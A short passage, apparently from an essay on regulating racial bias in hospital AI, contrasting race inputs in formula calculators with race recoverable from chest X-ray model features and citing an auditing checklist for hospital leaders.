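The duty to search for risky tools is also easier to apply to formulas than to neural networks. A hospital can easily see that a kidney calculator has a box for race. A chest X-ray model has no such input, even if a probe could recover race from its features, so a hospital might reasonably conclude that it need not examine the model. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a patient would struggle to show that the model had treated them differently because of their race. Some hospitals may go further than the law requires. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers hospital leaders a checklist for auditing a tool before they buy it and criteria for deciding when race or ancestry should remain in a model.
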